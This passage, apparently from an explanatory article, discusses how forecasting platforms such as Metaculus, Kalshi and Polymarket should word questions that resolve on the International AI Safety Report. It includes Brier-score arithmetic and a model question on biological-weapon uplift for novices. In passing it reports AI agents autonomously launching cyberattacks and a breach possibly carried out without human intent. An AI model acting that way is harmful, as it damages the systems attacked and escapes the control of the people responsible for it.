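A one-person source is also easy to influence. A journalist with a bet on the outcome could ask Bengio a question meant to draw out the statement that would win it. Robinhood bars employees of the source agency, and anyone who holds material non-public information, from trading its growth contract, but a similar ban would not stop someone from prompting the answer this way.

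### A named edition and layer

> One named layer of one named edition decides the question. No other text counts.

Metaculus gives an example of a clear question that almost follows this pattern: what will the United States score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050? The question names a report and an edition but doesn't need to name a layer, because a score is the same wherever it appears. The International AI Safety Report's wording can differ between layers, so naming the layer removes some of the ambiguity that a score would avoid.

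This rule also saves time. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* rule out most questions that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. A resolver can read a key information box in two or three minutes, whereas the February edition has more than 150 pages before its references. The guidelines also recommend the "Clairvoyance Test", which they credit to the forecasting researcher Phil Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether its criteria had been met. A question about next year's edition would pass if it named the biology box, but not if it cited only "the Report", because that doesn't specify which page counts.

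The weakness is that the question writer chooses the layer before seeing the edition, which may not include it. The 2025 edition had a Chair's note, for example, but the 2026 edition did not. The chosen layer may also leave out the most relevant finding, as the February cyber box does with the speed of attacks.

Naming a layer also doesn't guarantee that it will be consistent. In the January 2025 biology box, Bengio wrote that AI was "lowering some barriers to chemical and biological weapons development for both novices and experts". In the next sentence, he called the new models' practical usefulness to novices uncertain. Both sentences are in the same bullet point, so a question that named the right edition and box would still have needed a list of the phrases that would resolve it.

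### What platforms do when a source is unclear or disappears

Metaculus has two labels for questions it can't resolve, and it doesn't score questions with either label. "Ambiguous" is for cases where nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" is for cases where the facts are clear but the question isn't. A dispute over the biology question would normally end in annulment, because anyone can read what the Report states but the question doesn't specify which sentence counts.

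If a source becomes "defunct, obsolete, or inadequate", Metaculus will try "to replace it with a functional equivalent". This default is sensible for unemployment figures but risky for the Report, because staff looking for a replacement would quickly find the UN panel, which is a separate body. Metaculus lets a question's author prevent this by including the sentence "This question tracks publications by [this source], regardless of publications by other sources."

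Kalshi gives itself more discretion. In a 2022 filing with the US commodities regulator, it said it could switch to a new source if that source was "objective and verifiable". Rule changes it filed in 2024 let it decide "a fair payout allocation" between the two sides if missing data leaves the outcome unknown. If an edition of the report were missing, Kalshi might therefore pay both sides something instead of returning everyone's money.

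A question needs a deadline in case publication is late. A recession contract at Kalshi can expire when the relevant growth figure comes out or one week after its scheduled release. The Report has no fixed schedule, so a question about it needs a calendar date instead. Polymarket Guide describes a stricter rule for US executive orders, under which a market resolves as No if the order has not appeared in the Federal Register by noon the next day, even if the president signed it.

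Many Polymarket questions also allow "a consensus of credible reporting" to stand in for the official source. Polymarket Guide says voters have applied this inconsistently, accepting press reports for New York's Democratic mayoral primary but rejecting them for an IndyCar race with a similar clause. The clause would be particularly unsuitable for questions about the Report, since summaries tend to omit the qualifications that decide the answer. A law firm's blog post, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, paraphrases the biology section as finding that AI systems help with laboratory work, "thereby reducing barriers to harmful workflows". The paraphrase is fair, and the post later mentions the uncertainty about real-world risk, but the sentence doesn't specify whose barriers are reduced or compare AI with the internet, and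 the biology question depends on both.

### The test questions under each rule

This section assumes that all three questions opened on 1 January 2025 and closed on 5 December 2026. The first statement is the January 2025 edition and the latest is the February 2026 edition, and every layer counts equally. Under the Chair rule, anything Bengio signed or said in any role counts. The fourth rule uses the key information boxes of the February 2026 edition. "Ambiguous" means that two careful resolvers could disagree.

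| Question | First statement | Latest statement | Chair's statement | Named edition and layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | **Ambiguous:** "helping novices" (text), but usefulness "remains uncertain" (box) | **Ambiguous:** "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone" (text), with no mention of novices | **No:** "could now assist", with no mention of novices or the internet | **No:** developers were "unable to exclude the possibility" |
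| Cyber effect | **No:** AI "can make it easier or faster" to attack, which describes an ability | **Ambiguous:** "observed increases in attack speed and scale" (text), but effect "remains uncertain" (box) | **Ambiguous:** help to hackers has outgrown defences, known only from a paraphrase | **No:** effect on scale and severity "remains uncertain" |
| Autonomous attack | **No:** "have not yet autonomously executed real-world intrusions" | **No:** "have not been reported" | **Ambiguous:** agents "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks", perhaps without completing every stage | **No:** "have not been reported" |

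Five of the nine cells under the first three rules are ambiguous, and none under the fourth are. The choice of layer partly explains this. If the source were the section text of the same edition, the cyber effect question would resolve as Yes, because Bengio and colleagues wrote there that AI is contributing to faster attacks, but the biology question would still be ambiguous.

Naming a layer therefore settles which statement counts before anyone has made a forecast, when nobody yet knows which side the choice will favour. People will still disagree about which sentence matters most.

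The choice of rule matters least for the autonomous attack question, which has the same answer under three rules. The question is whether one kind of event has happened, so the answer depends less on adjectives. Only the Chair's rule includes the break-ins of summer 2026, and under that rule it is unclear whether "launched" covers every stage of an attack.

### What the choice of rule costs a forecaster

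The Brier score, a common way to grade a forecast, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives the biology question 40% would score 0.36 if it resolves Yes and 0.16 if it resolves No.

$$\text{Yes: } (0.40 - 1)^2 = 0.36 \qquad\qquad \text{No: } (0.40 - 0)^2 = 0.16$$

On the January 2025 edition, a resolver who relied on the section text could choose Yes, and one who relied on "remains uncertain" could choose No. One choice would give the forecaster more than double the Brier score of the other. The difference of 0.20 is large compared with the Metaculus community's combined forecast, which had a Brier score of 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. If the platform annuls the question, the forecaster gets no score.

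A vague question also makes the forecast itself less useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks the next edition's section text has a 90% chance of supporting Yes and its box only a 10% chance. The question doesn't name a layer, and the forecaster thinks there is a 37.5% chance that the resolver will use the text. The right forecast is then

$$0.375 \times 0.9 + 0.625 \times 0.1 = 0.40$$

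The forecaster is fairly sure about both layers and is mostly guessing about the resolver, but someone who saw that 40% would probably think the forecaster was unsure what the edition would contain.

A calibrated forecaster who gives a probability of $p$ has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 at 40% and 0.09 at either 90% or 10%. Naming the layer the question resolves on, whichever one it is, would improve the expected score by 0.15, even if forecasters learned nothing new about AI.

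### When each rule is the right choice

Resolving on the first statement is right for questions about news, such as whether the next publication will mention the Hugging Face breach. It also suits short tournaments, where forecasters need results before the end. The question should use the words "the next publication", because "the Report" could mean one that is already out.

A question should resolve on the latest statement when the reader needs to know the Report's position on a particular day. For instance, a ministry preparing for a summit might want to know what the assessment will be when delegates arrive. The question should be void if no new publication appears after it opens.

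A question about what Bengio, the Chair, will say should resolve on his own statements. Whether he will publicly say that AI has helped somebody make a biological weapon is a good question, and it might resolve Yes months before any edition of the Report says so. The question's title should name Bengio, not the Report.

Resolving a question on a named edition and layer is best for most other purposes, especially if money is at stake or the results will be used to compare forecasters.

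### A model question

This version of the biology question is written for the next edition.

> **Will the biology key information box in the next edition of the International AI Safety Report state that general-purpose AI gives novices meaningful help towards making a biological weapon, beyond what the internet gives?**
>
> 1. **Edition.** The first full edition published after 5 December 2026 decides the question. Key Updates, press releases, articles and interviews do not count.
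> 2. **Passage.** Only the key information box of the section covering biological weapons counts. If that section has no box, the executive summary's passage on biological weapons replaces it.
> 3. **What counts as Yes.** The box must state, as the writers' own finding or as a result of studies, that AI now gives or can give such help. The statement must refer to novices, non-experts or people with little training. It must compare AI with the internet or other existing tools, or use the word "uplift". It must also call the help meaningful, significant, substantial or material, or put novices' success with AI at 1.5 times the baseline or more. "Suggests" and "indicates" are strong enough, but "could", "may" and "might" are not.
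> 4. **"Could not rule out".** A statement that developers or anyone else could not rule out such help does not count towards Yes. Neither does a view that the writers attribute only to "some experts".
> 5. **Conflict.** The answer is No if the box also describes the same help as uncertain or unproven. Doubt about the effect on real-world risk does not make the answer No.
> 6. **Silence.** The answer is No if the box contains no statement that meets clause 3, even if it does not mention novices.
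> 7. **Corrections.** The English text online at midnight UTC seven days after publication is final.
> 8. **Successor body.** Only the International AI Safety Report counts, not publications by other bodies, including the UN's scientific panel. A change of Chair makes no difference.
> 9. **Void.** The question is void if no edition appears by 31 December 2027, or if the edition does not cover biological weapons or has neither the box nor the summary passage described in clause 2.

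A question writer can test criteria like these on existing editions. The January 2025 box resolves No because "lowering some barriers" makes no comparison and doesn't state the size of the help, and because the next sentence describes the models' usefulness to novices as uncertain. The February 2026 box resolves No under clause 4.

A Yes is still quite possible. Bengio and colleagues already wrote in the February section text that studies suggest AI can give "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone". That sentence would qualify if they moved it to the box and added "to novices".

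The list of adjectives in clause 3 is crude, and the figure of 1.5 is arbitrary, but they replace the resolver's own idea of "meaningful" with one that forecasters can see in advance. A strong sentence with an unlisted adjective, such as "considerable", would fail. Letting the resolver judge synonyms instead would bring back some of the uncertainty the clause is meant to remove.

Clause 4 addresses a problem that has already come up in a real question. Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?* required a public disclosure that a system "qualifies for ASL-3", one of Anthropic's safety levels. The disclosure had to mention the framework explicitly, and the question's creator warned, "I will not directly litigate what counts." Anthropic later applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them. Deciding whether such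 a model "qualifies" raises the same problem as deciding whether "could not rule out" is a finding. The creator's fallback, a one-week poll about which sources were credible, would not have settled it.

A question needs a rule for how it resolves if the report doesn't address the claim. Metaculus warns against questions that have no clear way to resolve No, because they can then realistically only resolve Yes or be annulled, which gives forecasters an incentive to lean towards Yes. An edition could easily omit novices from its box, and nobody will add a sentence just to deny a forecasting question's claim. If the next edition drops biological weapons altogether, as the second dropped copyright, clause 9 makes the question void.

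Clause 7 allows seven days for corrections, which leaves time to fix an obvious slip without keeping the question unsettled for months. Kalshi's growth contract allows almost no time for corrections, and Polymarket's earthquake market allows a day. Clause 7 allows more because the Chair's office replaced its February press release after two days, according to AAP, and a long report may take longer to fix.

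If people can win money, the question also needs a rule about who may take part. Many of the February edition's contributors and reviewers would have known roughly what the biology box contained before publication. A ban like Robinhood's should cover all of them.

The other two test questions need different layers. The section text is better for the cyber effect question because the February box left out speed. The autonomous attack question should cover both the cyber section and the section on loss of control, since the Hugging Face breach could appear in either. It should also specify whether an attack counts when no human intended it.
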